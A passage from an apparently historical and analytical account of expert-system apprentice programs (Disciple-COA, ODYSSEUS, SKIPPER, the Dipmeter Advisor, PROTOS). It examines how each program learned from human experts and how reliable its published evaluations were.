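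Disciple-COA took part in the next evaluation, in July 1999, along with three other programs that critiqued battle plans. Teknowledge and Cycorp built one on CYC, and two groups at the Information Sciences Institute built the others on systems called Expect and Loom. The evaluators posed sets of questions about increasingly complex plans. For the three hardest sets, they released model answers after the initial test and gave each team a limited time to repair its program and answer again.

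A panel of domain experts marked the answers. Correctness counted for 50% of the marks, justification for 30%, clarity to a layperson for 10% and citation of sources for 10%. A program could earn another 10% by suggesting how to correct the plan. Recall was a program's total score divided by the number of model answers, and precision was that score divided by the number of answers it gave.

| Critic | Recall | Precision |
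|---|---|---|
| Disciple-COA | 114.69% | 81.99% |
| Loom | 70.20% | 57.48% |
| Expect | 63.71% | 76.01% |
| CYC | 56.81% | 62.61% |

Disciple-COA's recall exceeded 100% because it earned marks for good answers that the evaluators had not thought of. It gave about 1.4 answers for every model answer, calculated by dividing its recall by its precision. Its lead in precision was much smaller than its lead in recall. The group's two papers define precision differently. According to Boicu and colleagues, the divisor includes only correct answers, in which case wrong answers would not have lowered precision.

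Disciple-COA was the best of the four on both measures. Its knowledge base also grew by 46% in eight days, to 342 rules. Its developers and subject-matter experts had extended the knowledge base together, so the scores don't show what experts could teach by themselves. The scores also don't isolate the effect of the learning method, because the teams differed in many other ways, including which parts of the overall problem they worked on.

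### Four officers at Fort Leavenworth

A month later, the group tested whether non-programmers could teach the system, at an army laboratory in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Two lieutenant colonels and two majors, none of whom had built a knowledge base before, received about 16 hours of training over three days. On the fourth day, each taught a separate copy of Disciple-COA that had the complete ontology but no rules. A knowledge engineer supervised each officer but gave little or no help with the teaching.

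In the morning, the officers taught the program to assess plans according to the principle of the offensive, which took 101 minutes on average and produced 14 rules. In the afternoon they taught it the principle of security, which took 72 minutes and produced 12 rules. Each officer taught 26 rules in just under three hours, or about one every seven minutes.

This was fast, but the researchers had already worked out how to break an assessment into questions. They gave the officers sample task reductions for these principles and discussed them before the teaching began, so the officers only had to enter the steps, choose explanations and correct the program's proposals. The experiment shows that officers could operate the program after two days' worth of training, but not that they could teach it their own reasoning.

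By the end, the program correctly identified 17 strengths and weaknesses in the three plans the officers had used to teach it, so the result doesn't measure how well the rules worked on new plans.

After a week with the program's developers, the four officers also filled in a questionnaire, which asked them to bear in mind that the program was a research prototype. Their answers amounted to 82% for how well it suited their organizations, 76% for its likely effect on their work and 74% for usability.

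### Courses at the Army War College

For the Rapid Knowledge Formation programme, the group worked with the US Army War College on a different military problem, identifying a force's centre of gravity. This is the force's main source of strength, an idea from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz. Tecuci (2004), in *Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning*, described a program that lists candidates, such as a strong leader, then tests whether each has the capabilities it would need and drops those that do not. To qualify, a leader has to stay informed, communicate with the army and the people, have their support, and be irreplaceable.

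The War College used the program in two courses from 2001. In one, the developers taught the program the instructor's method beforehand, and students used it to help them analyse a war of their choice. This became part of the regular syllabus, so it was real use, unlike the trials of Disciple-COA. However, these students supplied facts about a war and did not teach the program how to reason.

Over three years, 38 officers took the other course, in which they taught personal copies of DISCIPLE and then evaluated them. They were asked whether a subject-matter expert could use DISCIPLE to build such a program "with limited assistance from a knowledge engineer". Ten strongly agreed, 20 agreed, 7 were neutral and 1 disagreed. This is encouraging, since these officers had tried teaching the program themselves. But their answers were opinions about what experts could do, and "limited assistance"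 can include a great deal of preparation.

### Thirteen experts and one knowledge base

The 2003 course included a more demanding experiment. The program could already identify leaders as candidate centres of gravity, using 18 rules and an ontology of 432 concepts and features, but it had no knowledge of how to test them. All 13 experts discussed how to test Saddam Hussein as Iraq's centre of gravity, which led to 37 additions to the ontology. They then split into five teams, and each team taught a copy of the program to test for one or two capabilities, using leaders from the 2003 Iraq war, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the war on terror.

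Teams at the War College spent an average of 5 hours and 28 minutes teaching and produced 3.53 rules an hour, or one every 17 minutes. With two or three people on each team, a rule took about 44 minutes of expert time. At that pace, 1,000 rules would take over 700 hours of expert time, compared with the 50 hours estimated from the ring example. The officers at Fort Leavenworth were much faster, probably in part because they had worked reductions to follow. The War College figure includes the time the experts spent describing the wars and putting their reasoning into words.

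A knowledge engineer then merged the five knowledge bases. Of the 99 new rules, 83 needed no changes, 12 needed refining and 4 had to be deleted. Most of the changes removed duplication or narrowed rules that were too general. Some overly general rules had therefore remained after the experts' corrections, which bears on Kodratoff and Tecuci's claim that overgeneralization is harmless when a user can correct it.

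The merged program then analysed a new case, North Korea in 2003. The teams judged 98.15% of its reasoning steps correct. This is better evidence than the Fort Leavenworth result because the case was new, but each team judged only the capabilities it had taught. Experts may be lenient toward their own rules, or may overlook errors that they themselves taught the program. The figure also covers only the steps the program took, so it might not reflect a failure to consider something important about North Korea's leader.

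Each team worked on its own capabilities, so the experts had few chances to contradict each other. Tecuci left handling inconsistent rules from different experts to future work. DISCIPLE also still could not learn why an expert prefers one way of performing a task to another, and another proposed extension was to capture these preferences in learned metarules.

Tecuci also wrote that the knowledge engineer "still has a critical role to play". Besides merging the rules, the engineer had to make sure the ontology was fairly complete and correct and work out a general way of breaking the problem into tasks. Experts no longer had to write formal rules, but they found it hard to express their reasoning even in plain English and with this model to follow. The program had a modelling assistant that suggested possible questions and answers, but Tecuci thought it needed much more development.

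### Experts who wrote rules directly

Other groups in the Rapid Knowledge Formation programme also tried to get military knowledge from experts without using programmers as intermediaries. *A knowledge acquisition tool for course of action analysis* (Barker, Blythe and colleagues, 2003) presented SHAKEN, which domain experts tested on battle plans. The developers planned a version fit for operational use as future work. *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning* (Pool, Murray and colleagues, 2003) evaluated tools that experts used to write logical rules for criticizing courses of action, and described writing these rules as challenging for people with no background in logic.

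Russ (2003) reported in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* that experts using a system called KRAKEN entered about five to seven rules each in the second-year evaluation. The tasks were too different to compare this figure with the 26 rules per officer at Fort Leavenworth. KRAKEN's experts had to write rules, whereas the officers entered steps from worked examples and the program wrote the rules. One large rule may also cover as much as several small ones.

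Russ's remedy was to have a program learn rules from examples, without explanations. In one trial, the program had to learn that military forces can use any hard-surfaced road at least 4 metres wide. From randomly generated examples, it produced a rule with seven conditions, including a maximum width of 6 metres, because none of the examples was wider. The program then removed every condition that did not help to exclude an unusable road, which left the correct two. This worked because the examples included the right kinds of unusable road. With DISCIPLE, an expert could have looked at a single road and identified the surface and the minimum width as the reasons it was usable.

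None of the DISCIPLE experiments compared experts with professional knowledge engineers doing the same job. *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools* (Schrag, Pool and colleagues, 2022) describes a large experiment in which both groups built knowledge bases to the same specification. Without such a comparison for DISCIPLE, it's hard to tell how much time it saved overall, particularly because the reported teaching times leave out most of the engineers' preparation.

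### Intelligence analysis and cybersecurity

The group later moved from battle plans to assessing evidence. The Learning Agents Center's *Publications* page lists papers from 2005 onward on assistants for intelligence analysts. One of these assistants, Disciple-LTA, learned from an analyst, provided tutoring, and helped with the analysis itself. TIACRITIS, which followed in 2010, taught intelligence analysis and had its own textbook. Cogent came next and helped analysts build arguments from evidence. A related program, sInvestigator, taught critical thinking in science classes.

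From 2015, the group also worked on detecting advanced persistent threats, intrusions in which skilled attackers remain hidden in a network for a long time. By 2018 it had described how to integrate such assistants into cybersecurity operations centres, and a 2021 book chapter covered automating the investigation of these threats. The group kept the idea of an instructable program in this work, for example in a 2019 paper on "instructable cognitive agents" that reason from evidence.

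It is unclear whether anyone still uses these programs in 2025 or 2026. The clearest sign of continued use in teaching is a 2008 disc with the centre-of-gravity program and lecture notes, which the Learning Agents Center lists as used in courses at the Army War College and the Air War College. The latest publications on the Center's list, both from 2024, are a general report on artificial intelligence and a conference paper on evidence-based reasoning in medical assessment. Neither title refers to DISCIPLE or its successors.

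## How ODYSSEUS learned from a physician's unexplained questions

ODYSSEUS, which Wilkins developed for medical diagnosis in the 1980s, watched a physician ask about a patient and tried to work out the reasons for the questions, whereas DISCIPLE asked its expert for reasons. When ODYSSEUS could not explain a question, it searched for a missing medical fact that would explain it. Unlike LEAP, it could therefore learn things that its theory did not already imply.

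### Keeping medicine apart from strategy

To explain a physician's question, a program needs to know something about how physicians conduct a diagnosis, as well as about diseases. MYCIN's rules mixed these two kinds of knowledge. NEOMYCIN, a reorganized version of MYCIN, separated them, and ODYSSEUS was built around this separation.

The original purpose was teaching. William Clancey had built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules as its subject material, and had found that the rules left out much of what a student needs to be told. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, took apart a typical rule to show the problem. In slightly shortened form:

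```
IF    the infection is meningitis
      the meningitis is bacterial
      only circumstantial evidence is available
      the patient is at least 17 years old
      the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  there is suggestive evidence that the organism
      is Diplococcus pneumoniae
```

Only part of this rule is about the link between alcoholism and a bacterium. The first two conditions are in that order because MYCIN considers general categories of disease before specific ones, but this strategy isn't stated anywhere in the program. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The condition about circumstantial evidence applies a general principle that a patient's history is still useful when laboratory results are available, but should be given less weight. This principle isn't stated in MYCIN either, although 40 pairs of rules apply it.

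NEOMYCIN stores these things separately. Its medical knowledge includes a taxonomy of diseases, causal links, associations between findings and diseases, and descriptions of how diseases develop. Its strategy is a set of metarules, which do not mention any particular disease. Many of them refer to the differential, the list of diseases currently under consideration. One metarule reads, in essence:

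```
IF    two items on the differential differ in some feature
      of the disease process
THEN  ask a question that differentiates between them
```

The published sample case is Mike, a 4-year-old boy with double vision. The program classifies this as an abnormal neurological sign and adds meningitis to the differential, with a strength of 0.7 on MYCIN's scale. Neurological signs also have a follow-up question, so the program asks how many days Mike has had the problem. The answer is 13, which counts as weak evidence for chronic meningitis (0.3) and against acute meningitis (−0.3).

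So the explanation of this question has a medical part (the duration of a neurological sign is worth knowing) and a strategic part (the program is following up a new finding). ODYSSEUS looked for explanations of the same form. It tried to link a physician's question, through metarules and medical facts, to a strategic goal such as testing a hypothesis or telling two diseases apart.

Clancey's group later generalized NEOMYCIN into HERACLES, a shell that keeps NEOMYCIN's strategy and leaves the facts to be filled in. It was meant for any problem whose solution is chosen from a fixed list. Wilkins's main experiments used MINERVA, a later system of the same kind.

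The separation also helps a program learn. If a physician asks about alcoholism and no MYCIN rule explains the question, the missing knowledge could be almost anything. Metarules let the program work out what sort of fact would justify the question. The metarule above, for example, requires two diseases on the differential and a feature in which they differ. If the program has the diseases but no record of such a feature, it has a fairly exact description of what to look for. Wilkins's thesis, *Apprenticeship learning techniques for knowledge-based systems*, presents as its major accomplishment the idea that an explicit strategy for a class of problems, such as diagnosis, gives a program a basis for learning the facts of one domain.

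The same method can also be used to teach students. If a tutoring program watches a medical student and cannot explain a question, it can treat this as a sign of a gap in the student's knowledge rather than in its own knowledge base. According to the thesis, ODYSSEUS was the first program to use one technique to transfer expertise both to and from a knowledge base. The program has to be told whether it is watching a physician or a student, because an unexplained question looks the same in both cases.

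### Too many possible reasons

Most questions, however, had too many explanations. In 1985, an early version of ODYSSEUS generated and ranked the possible justifications for each of the physician's actions. It found about ten per action on average and up to about a hundred for some.

A single question can have several possible explanations. Suppose a patient has a stiff neck and the physician asks about headaches. NEOMYCIN has a rule that a stiff neck and a headache together should bring meningitis to mind, so the physician may be checking for the second symptom. If meningitis is already on the differential, the physician may be looking for more evidence of it. The question could also help to distinguish meningitis from a neck injury, or be one that this physician asks every patient.

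The ambiguity multiplies over a consultation. If each of 30 questions has ten possible justifications and every combination is possible, there are 10³⁰ ways to interpret the session. In most of them, the physician would change purpose at every step, so a program can rule out many by assuming some continuity. But the questions alone don't establish that the physician thinks this way.

Donoho and Wilkins (1994) recall in *Exploiting the Ordering of Observed Problem-solving Steps for Knowledge Base Refinement* that ODYSSEUS also required the physician to state at each step which diagnosis was in focus. This removes many competing justifications. For example, if the physician has just named migraine, an explanation in terms of meningitis is much less plausible. It also makes the method less like pure observation, since the physician had to put a strategy into words while solving the case.

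ODYSSEUS detected a gap in its knowledge only when it could not explain a physician's question at all. Because an ordinary question had about ten justifications, many gaps could stay hidden. For example, if a physician asked about headaches because of a connection missing from the program's knowledge, ODYSSEUS could still find several other justifications.

### The question about visual problems

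In an example from Wilkins, a physician asks whether a patient has visual problems, and ODYSSEUS finds no explanation for the question. To repair this failure, it chains backward through the metarules, from the question toward the goals that could have produced it, and looks for a chain that one additional fact would complete. It conjectures this fact and tests it against a set of patient cases.

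A simplified version, with an invented patient and metarules in the style of NEOMYCIN's, shows how this works. Suppose the patient has a headache, and the differential contains migraine and tension headache. Two of the metarules are:

```
M1   to make a diagnosis,
     test a hypothesis H that is on the differential

M2   to test a hypothesis H,
     ask about a finding F that is evidence for H
```

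The program starts from the observed question, so F is "visual problems". M2 could have produced this question if the physician was testing some hypothesis H and visual problems are evidence for H. M1 supplies the hypotheses, because either disease on the differential would be a reasonable one to test. For migraine, the chain looks like this:

| What the explanation needs | Status |
|---|---|
| The physician is trying to make a diagnosis | given |
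| Migraine is on the differential | in the program's record of the case |
| Visual problems are evidence for migraine | missing |

Adding the third line to the program's knowledge would explain the question. Tension headache produces a second chain with its own missing fact, so the program now has two conjectures. At most one needs to be true to explain the question.

ODYSSEUS checks these conjectures against the patient cases. Suppose the records contain 20 patients with migraine, 8 of whom had visual problems, and 80 patients with other conditions, 12 of whom did. Visual problems are then present in 40% of the migraine patients and 15% of the rest, which supports the first conjecture. If only 2 of 15 patients with tension headache (about 13%) had visual problems, the second conjecture has no support.

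A program that looked for associations in the records alone would have to try every finding with every disease, and some of the associations it found would be due to chance. Explaining the physician's question reduces the search to a couple of candidates that a competent person apparently considered relevant. The records then provide evidence that a candidate is true, which the question cannot do.

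Confirming a conjectured fact from the records does not show that it was the physician's reason for asking. The physician may have asked about vision because of a possible brain tumour, a diagnosis the program was not considering. ODYSSEUS could still conjecture a fact about migraine, confirm it from the records and store it. The new fact would be correct and perhaps useful, even though the program had misread the question. This may not matter much for improving a knowledge base, but it would matter if the program had to explain to a student why the physician asked.

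### What ODYSSEUS took for granted

The method assumes that a single fault causes each failure. The tumour example breaks this assumption. The program lacks both the fact that would have put the tumour on the differential and the fact that links the tumour to visual problems, so adding only one fact would not complete the chain of reasoning.

Allowing two missing facts would make the search much larger. With five diseases on the differential, there are five conjectures of the form "visual problems are evidence for H". If the physician could also be thinking of any of 50 other diseases, and any of 20 findings in the case could have suggested it, that adds 50 × 20 = 1,000 pairs of conjectures, and the program would have to find support for both conjectures in a pair. Restricting the search to one missing fact keeps it manageable but biases the program toward explanations close to its existing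 knowledge.

ODYSSEUS was also limited because Wilkins had tests for conjectures about only 3 of the 19 kinds of fact that made up its medical knowledge. The other kinds were probably harder to test. A program can check an evidential link by counting how often a finding accompanies a disease in patient records. Other facts in a system like NEOMYCIN concern which follow-up questions to ask when a sign appears, or which combination of findings should bring a disease to mind. Hospital records of findings and diagnoses don't show whether it was a good idea to ask a question early.

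ODYSSEUS also treated its metarules as a complete and correct account of the physician's strategy, so when it could not explain a question, it always attributed the failure to its medical facts. If the physician had a habit that the metarules left out, such as asking every patient about recent travel, the program would look for a medical fact to explain a question that had nothing to do with the case.

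Donoho and Wilkins examined this kind of assumption with a smaller problem, the diagnosis of hearing loss. In their example, an expert asks about a patient in this order: 

1. Is the patient over 60? Yes.
2. Is there a history of nausea? No.
3. Is there a history of exposure to noise? No.
4. What does the air-conduction hearing test show? Normal.
5. What type is the tympanogram, a test of the eardrum? Type A.

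The expert then diagnoses age-related hearing loss. The program that is watching has four rules:

| Rule | Conditions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 60, noise history, type A tympanogram | loss from age and noise |
| 2 | not over 60, mild loss on air-conduction test | loss of unknown cause |
| 3 | over 60, very poor speech score, no nausea | age-related loss, possible Ménière's disease |
| 4 | over 60, no dizziness, type A tympanogram | age-related loss |

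Without any assumption about the expert, the program can't detect a gap, because the expert might be asking questions at random. If it assumes only that the expert never asks an irrelevant question, the fourth question reveals a gap because no rule explains it. Air conduction appears only in rule 2, which the answer to the first question has already excluded. If the expert had asked about air conduction first, rule 2 would have explained the question.

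The second question passes this check because rule 3 mentions nausea. But suppose the program also assumes that the expert picks one diagnosis and tests it until the evidence settles it. An expert testing rule 3 would go on to check the speech score. This expert asks about noise instead, so Donoho and Wilkins conclude that rule 3 was not the reason for the question about nausea, which leaves that question unexplained as well.

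The stronger assumption therefore reveals a second gap, but it could just as easily produce a false one. A real expert might start on one diagnosis, think of something more urgent and return to the first later. A program with strict expectations would treat each change of direction as evidence of missing knowledge. ODYSSEUS had a much more elaborate strategy, with more ways to explain a question, but it faced the same trade-off between overlooking gaps and reporting false ones.

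### The evaluation on 112 cases

Wilkins tested the method on 112 patient cases. The initial knowledge base diagnosed 32 of them correctly, and correcting its existing rules raised this to 62. Wilkins then compared two ways of adding knowledge to the corrected knowledge base. Case-based learning used solved cases rather than a physician's questions, while in apprenticeship learning ODYSSEUS watched a physician.

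| Knowledge base | Correct out of 112 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 32 | 29% |
| After correcting existing rules | 62 | 55% |
| Corrected, plus case-based learning | 68 | 61% |
| Corrected, plus apprenticeship learning | 73 | 65% |

For apprenticeship learning, the physician worked through only two cases, asking about 30 questions in each. ODYSSEUS learned ten items of knowledge from them. Adding these items raised the number of cases diagnosed correctly from 62 to 73, a gain of 11 out of the 50 that the corrected knowledge base still got wrong. Such a large gain from two consultations supports the idea that unexplained questions are a good place to look for missing knowledge.

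The overall rise from 32 to 73 correct diagnoses is a less useful figure, because 30 of the 41 additional diagnoses came from repairing old rules before the program had learned anything from the physician's questions. Watching the physician accounted for the other 11, about a quarter of the improvement.

The lead over case-based learning is small as well. Both versions diagnosed the same 112 patients, so the comparison depends on the patients they disagreed about. The most favourable possibility for apprenticeship learning is that it got everything right that the other method did, plus five more. If the two methods were really equally good, all five disagreements would still go the same way, in one direction or the other, with a probability of

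2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

or about one time in 16. Any other pattern of disagreements, such as eight in one direction and three in the other, would be weaker evidence. The results are compatible with apprenticeship learning being better, but five cases are too few to establish it, particularly with one physician and two training cases. A different pair of patients would have prompted different questions and perhaps exposed less important gaps.

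ODYSSEUS tested its conjectures on patient cases, and it is unclear whether these were separate from the 112 cases Wilkins used to measure the result. If they overlapped, ODYSSEUS kept facts partly because they fitted the patients it would later diagnose, and the 73 correct diagnoses would overstate how well it would do on new patients. The overlap would most distort the comparison with the 62 correct before learning. It would distort the comparison between the two learning methods less if both used the same records.

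The physician misdiagnosed one of the two training cases, but the program's performance still improved. ODYSSEUS learned from the physician's questions, and a physician can ask the right questions but weigh the answers badly. When the program tested a conjecture, it did so against other patients, so the mistaken diagnosis did not serve as evidence. For the three kinds of fact that had tests, testing could also keep false beliefs out of the knowledge base.

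A single wrong diagnosis is weak evidence of how much error the method can tolerate. If a physician goes wrong early and spends 20 questions pursuing a disease the patient doesn't have, those questions will mostly concern that disease, and ODYSSEUS might still learn correct facts about it. But ODYSSEUS assumes that the physician's strategy is correct, so when a confused physician asks irrelevant questions, the program searches for medical facts to justify them.

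Wilkins writes that performance on bacterial meningitis fell, but the table shows 14 of 16 such cases correct both before and after learning. Either the text or the table is wrong, or the text refers to a different measure. The difference is tiny in a total of 112 cases, but a fall would be interesting because it would mean that new knowledge had made the program misdiagnose cases it used to get right.

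### Good rules that spoil each other's conclusions

Wilkins had reason to expect such harm. In the thesis, Wilkins discusses the limitations of apprenticeship learning at length and argues that the existing techniques for reasoning under uncertainty lead to a "sociopathic" knowledge base, whose rules are good individually but harmful together.

The way MYCIN combines evidence shows how this can happen. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, their combined strength is

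*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Suppose a knowledge base has a rule that blurred vision supports a brain tumour with strength 0.4. A patient with migraine has blurred vision and other symptoms that support migraine with strength 0.5. The program correctly diagnoses migraine, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. It then learns from a physician's question that difficulty reading also supports a tumour, again with strength 0.4. The new rule passes a test against the patient records because people with brain tumours report difficulty reading more often than other patients.

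But most patients with blurred vision have difficulty reading, so the second finding adds little to the first. The formula treats them as separate evidence anyway:

0.4 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64

The tumour now comes out ahead of migraine, and the program gets the case wrong. Either rule would have been harmless without the other.

This is a problem for any apprentice that learns one fact at a time and judges each by itself. Even when ODYSSEUS's explanation is right and the conjectured fact is true and supported by the records, adding the fact can make the knowledge base worse. Checking the overall score after every addition would catch some of the damage, but it would not identify which rule to remove. Removing the newest rule is not always best, because an older rule may be the weaker of the pair. Repairing existing rules, which produced 30 of the 41 gains on the 112 cases, may therefore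 be as important for an apprentice as learning new ones.

### Testing the method with a simulated expert

The evaluation of ODYSSEUS did not show why it still got 39 cases wrong. By 1994, Donoho and Wilkins thought the earlier work could not answer that question. ODYSSEUS had learned from a physician and had assumed that its model of the physician's strategy was right, so a disappointing result might come from a flaw in apprenticeship learning or from an error in that model.

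Their next program, SKIPPER, removed one of these possibilities by learning from another program instead of a physician, because that program did follow the strategy SKIPPER assumed. SKIPPER learned to diagnose hearing loss from a standard set of 226 patients with 24 possible diagnoses. It did not need the expert to indicate which diagnosis was in focus, since it inferred the likely ones from the answers so far.

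To repair a gap, SKIPPER begins with the unexplained question and builds a rule one condition at a time. In the published example, the question is the one about air conduction. The program starts with the rule that a mild loss on this test means age-related hearing loss. The rule applies to 76 of 150 training patients and is right about 28 of them, or 36.8%. SKIPPER then tries adding each fact that the expert had already learned when the question came up:

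| Conditions besides mild loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 36.8% |
| no nausea | 37.5% |
| no noise exposure | 45.4% |
| over 60 | 65.9% |
| over 60, no nausea | 70.3% |
| over 60, no noise exposure | 92.6% |
| over 60, no noise exposure, no nausea | 92.3% |

SKIPPER keeps the best addition each time and stops when nothing helps, so it stores the rule with 92.6% accuracy. The expert's question showed only that air conduction mattered. SKIPPER had to search the patient data to find which earlier answers mattered along with it, and Donoho and Wilkins acknowledged that the order of the questions was little help. After all the repairs, SKIPPER deletes any rule whose removal doesn't lower its accuracy on the training patients.

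For the experiment, C4.5, a program that learns rules from examples, produced a first set of rules from some of the patients. SKIPPER refined these rules using the same patients, and the remaining patients served as the test. Averaged over ten runs, some of the results were:

| Training patients | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.3% | 38.9% |
| 25 | 55.2% | 62.9% |
| 50 | 59.6% | 71.7% |
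| 100 | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| 150 | 75.0% | 85.4% |

Watching the expert improved accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points at every training set size. With 50 training patients and an expert to watch, SKIPPER was about as accurate as C4.5 alone with 125 patients, which reached 72.3%.

The separation between training and test patients is clearer here than it was with the 112 cases, but it isn't complete. Donoho and Wilkins made the simulated expert by running C4.5 on all 226 patients, including the test patients, so the order of the expert's questions gave SKIPPER some information about them. This is defensible because an expert is supposed to have more experience than the apprentice, but a physician's experience would not normally include the patients used to test the apprentice.

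The experiment gives good evidence that an apprentice can learn from the order of an expert's questions when it has the right model of the expert's strategy. It can't show how often a program would have the right model of a physician, because Donoho and Wilkins built an expert to match the model. They left more sophisticated strategies, like the one in NEOMYCIN, for future work.

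## What apprentices did with actions they could not explain

When ODYSSEUS could not explain a physician's question, it conjectured a missing fact. Other programs discarded the unexplained step, asked the expert about it, ran an experiment, or looked for patterns in further examples. The best response depends partly on what is wrong with the program's theory, and the program must first detect that something is wrong.

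### Three ways a theory can fall short

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli acknowledged in 1986 that it is unrealistic to expect a theory strong enough for proofs in most real subjects. They described three kinds of imperfect theory.

An incomplete theory lacks knowledge that a proof would need. For example, no theory of economics can prove why a certain company's shares doubled in a year. Such a theory may still suggest which facts are relevant, since the company's cash reserves plausibly are and its president's middle initial probably isn't.

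An intractable theory contains everything necessary, but reasoning with it takes too long. The rules of chess determine whether any move is good or bad, but nobody would use them to prove that moving the king's pawn two squares is a good opening. People use approximations, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe.

An inconsistent theory supports contradictory conclusions. In the stacking example, an end table weighs 5 by default, but the theory also calculates weight as volume times density. If a table has a volume of 10 and a density of 0.2, the theory gives it a weight of both 5 and 2. A program could then prove that a box weighing 3 is both lighter and heavier than the table.

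Rajamoney and DeJong (1987) pointed out in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* that these categories overlap. For instance, an approximation that makes chess manageable can also introduce contradictions. Their paper concentrated on symptoms that a program can detect: a gap in an explanation, a contradiction, several rival explanations, or a search that runs out of time or memory.

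One example of rival explanations involves a mixture of alcohol and water over a flame, with an unknown liquid collecting in a second container. The theory doesn't include the boiling points, so the program constructs one explanation in which the liquid is alcohol, one in which it is water and one in which it is both. The choice matters because the process is worth learning only if it achieves something useful, such as separating the alcohol from the water.

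### Explanations that are not the expert's

The program in this example can detect a problem because it found three explanations. If it had stopped after the first, or if its theory had included only water, it would have had a single explanation with no gaps or contradictions. That explanation could still have differed from the expert's. A silent misexplanation of this kind produces none of the four symptoms.

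Mistaking the expert's reason for an action does little harm when the explanation only has to show that a step works, as in LEAP's correctness proofs. But if the program is learning which circuit to prefer, or why a physician asked about headaches, a mistaken reason leads to wrong predictions.

Adding knowledge to the theory doesn't necessarily help. It fills gaps, but it also lets the program explain each action in more ways, and more of these explanations will differ from the expert's.

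When a program does notice a failure, each possible response carries its own risk:

| Response | What the expert has to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the example | Nothing more | The program discards good steps that its theory doesn't cover |
| Ask the expert | Explain the step or judge suggested reasons | Careless or superficial answers enter the theory |
| Conjecture a missing fact | Nothing more | The fact is true but had nothing to do with the step |
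| Run an experiment | Perhaps supervise it | The experiment wastes materials or causes damage |
| Look for patterns in more examples | Supply the examples | Coincidences become rules |

Asking the expert can also expose a wrong explanation that would otherwise go unnoticed, provided the program asks even about explanations that seem satisfactory. DISCIPLE did this routinely, which is one reason it needed so much of the expert's time.

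### Rejecting what LEAP could not verify

LEAP learns nothing from a circuit it cannot verify. If a student connects a wire to the wrong gate, the proof fails and LEAP does not learn a faulty rule. But it also learns nothing from good circuits whose correctness depends on laws missing from its theory. A designer's most original circuits may be the most likely to depend on such laws, and an apprentice would learn the most from them.

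Bareiss, Porter and Murray (1989), in *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases*, thought the method could not be used for most subjects. It requires a theory complete enough to explain every solution an expert presents and consistent enough to prove each one correct, and fields like medicine don't have one.

A proof can fail because the circuit is wrong or because the theory is incomplete. For small boolean circuits, a program could find out which by trying every combination of inputs: the designer made a mistake if any output is wrong, and otherwise the theory has a gap. This check quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and it is harder still for circuits that store information.

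LEAP can also accept a bad circuit, because its theory ignores parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of a little charge in wires and transistors. This charge takes time to build up and drain away, so a gate that drives a long wire switches more slowly than the theory predicts. In the timing example for the three NOR gates, the first gate's output was valid from 7 to 42 nanoseconds and the second's from 12 to 32. If a long wire delays the first output by 25 nanoseconds, it becomes valid at 32, just as the second one ends, so the third gate doesn't get the 3 nanoseconds of overlap it needs. LEAP's proof would still succeed, and it would accept the circuit.

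### Rules with approximate justifications

A project at Schlumberger, a company that surveys oil wells, allowed a program to use rules that were only approximately true, as long as it recorded the assumptions behind them. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985), in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, worked with the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system that inferred underground structures from the tilt of the rock layers along a borehole. One of its rules was, in simplified form:

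```
IF    there is a normal fault, and
      above it there is a red pattern
      less than 50 feet long
THEN  the fault is a late fault
```

A red pattern is a stretch of the borehole where the tilt increases with depth. A late fault forms after the surrounding rock has been compacted. Compacted rock doesn't bend easily, so the fault distorts only a thin region, which appears in the measurements as a short red pattern.

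The 50-foot limit comes from two assumptions based on the US Gulf Coast: the distorted region is less than 13 feet thick, and its angle is less than 75°. A borehole crosses more rock when the region is steeper. If the thickness is *t* and the angle is *θ*, the length of the crossing is

*L* = *t* / cos *θ*

With the two limiting values, this gives 13 / cos 75°, or about 50 feet.

Suppose an expert identifies a late fault where the red pattern is 60 feet long. The rule did not apply, so the program has to explain its failure by working backward through the justification to find assumptions that could have caused this type of error. It ignores definitions, which cannot be wrong. It also ignores the assumption that the borehole walls are intact, because a cave-in would make the pattern look shorter, not longer. That leaves two possible explanations: the region is thicker than assumed (about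 15.5 feet if the angle is 75°) or steeper (about 77.5° if the thickness is 13 feet).

The program can then look for other measurements that would settle the matter. If the case is unusual, it may be best to leave the rule unchanged and update the statistics. If such cases are common, the 50-foot limit should be higher. Smith and colleagues planned to present this analysis to a person, who would consider the alternative repairs.

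Even if all its assumptions hold, the justification does not prove the rule. In the theory, late faults produce short red patterns, but the rule infers a late fault from a short red pattern, as a doctor might suspect meningitis from a fever. A strictly correct rule would need many more conditions, including the angle of the fault, which geologists rarely know. Smith and colleagues therefore defended their rules as "convenient falsehoods", simple enough to use widely and accurate enough to avoid disaster.

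This approach handles exceptions better than LEAP's because it can reconsider a particular assumption without discarding the example or the whole rule. Its drawback is the work of entering justifications. The researchers entered about 65 beliefs by hand to justify this one rule, and they worried about asking experts to do the same for many rules. They had also built a prototype that generated rules and their justifications from an approximate theory, but they mostly assumed that the underlying theory was right. When it was wrong, the program could only discuss the problem with the expert.

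### How PROTOS questioned an expert about hearing disorders

PROTOS, a program developed at the University of Texas to diagnose hearing disorders, learned mainly by discussing each of its failures with an expert audiologist. It was an exemplar-based apprentice, which stored actual cases as examples of each disorder instead of deriving general rules. Porter, Bareiss and Holte argued in *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains* that programs that depend on abstract generalizations are largely ineffective where theories are weak or intractable. Storing cases avoids this difficulty, but the program then has to judge which cases are similar and find them efficiently.

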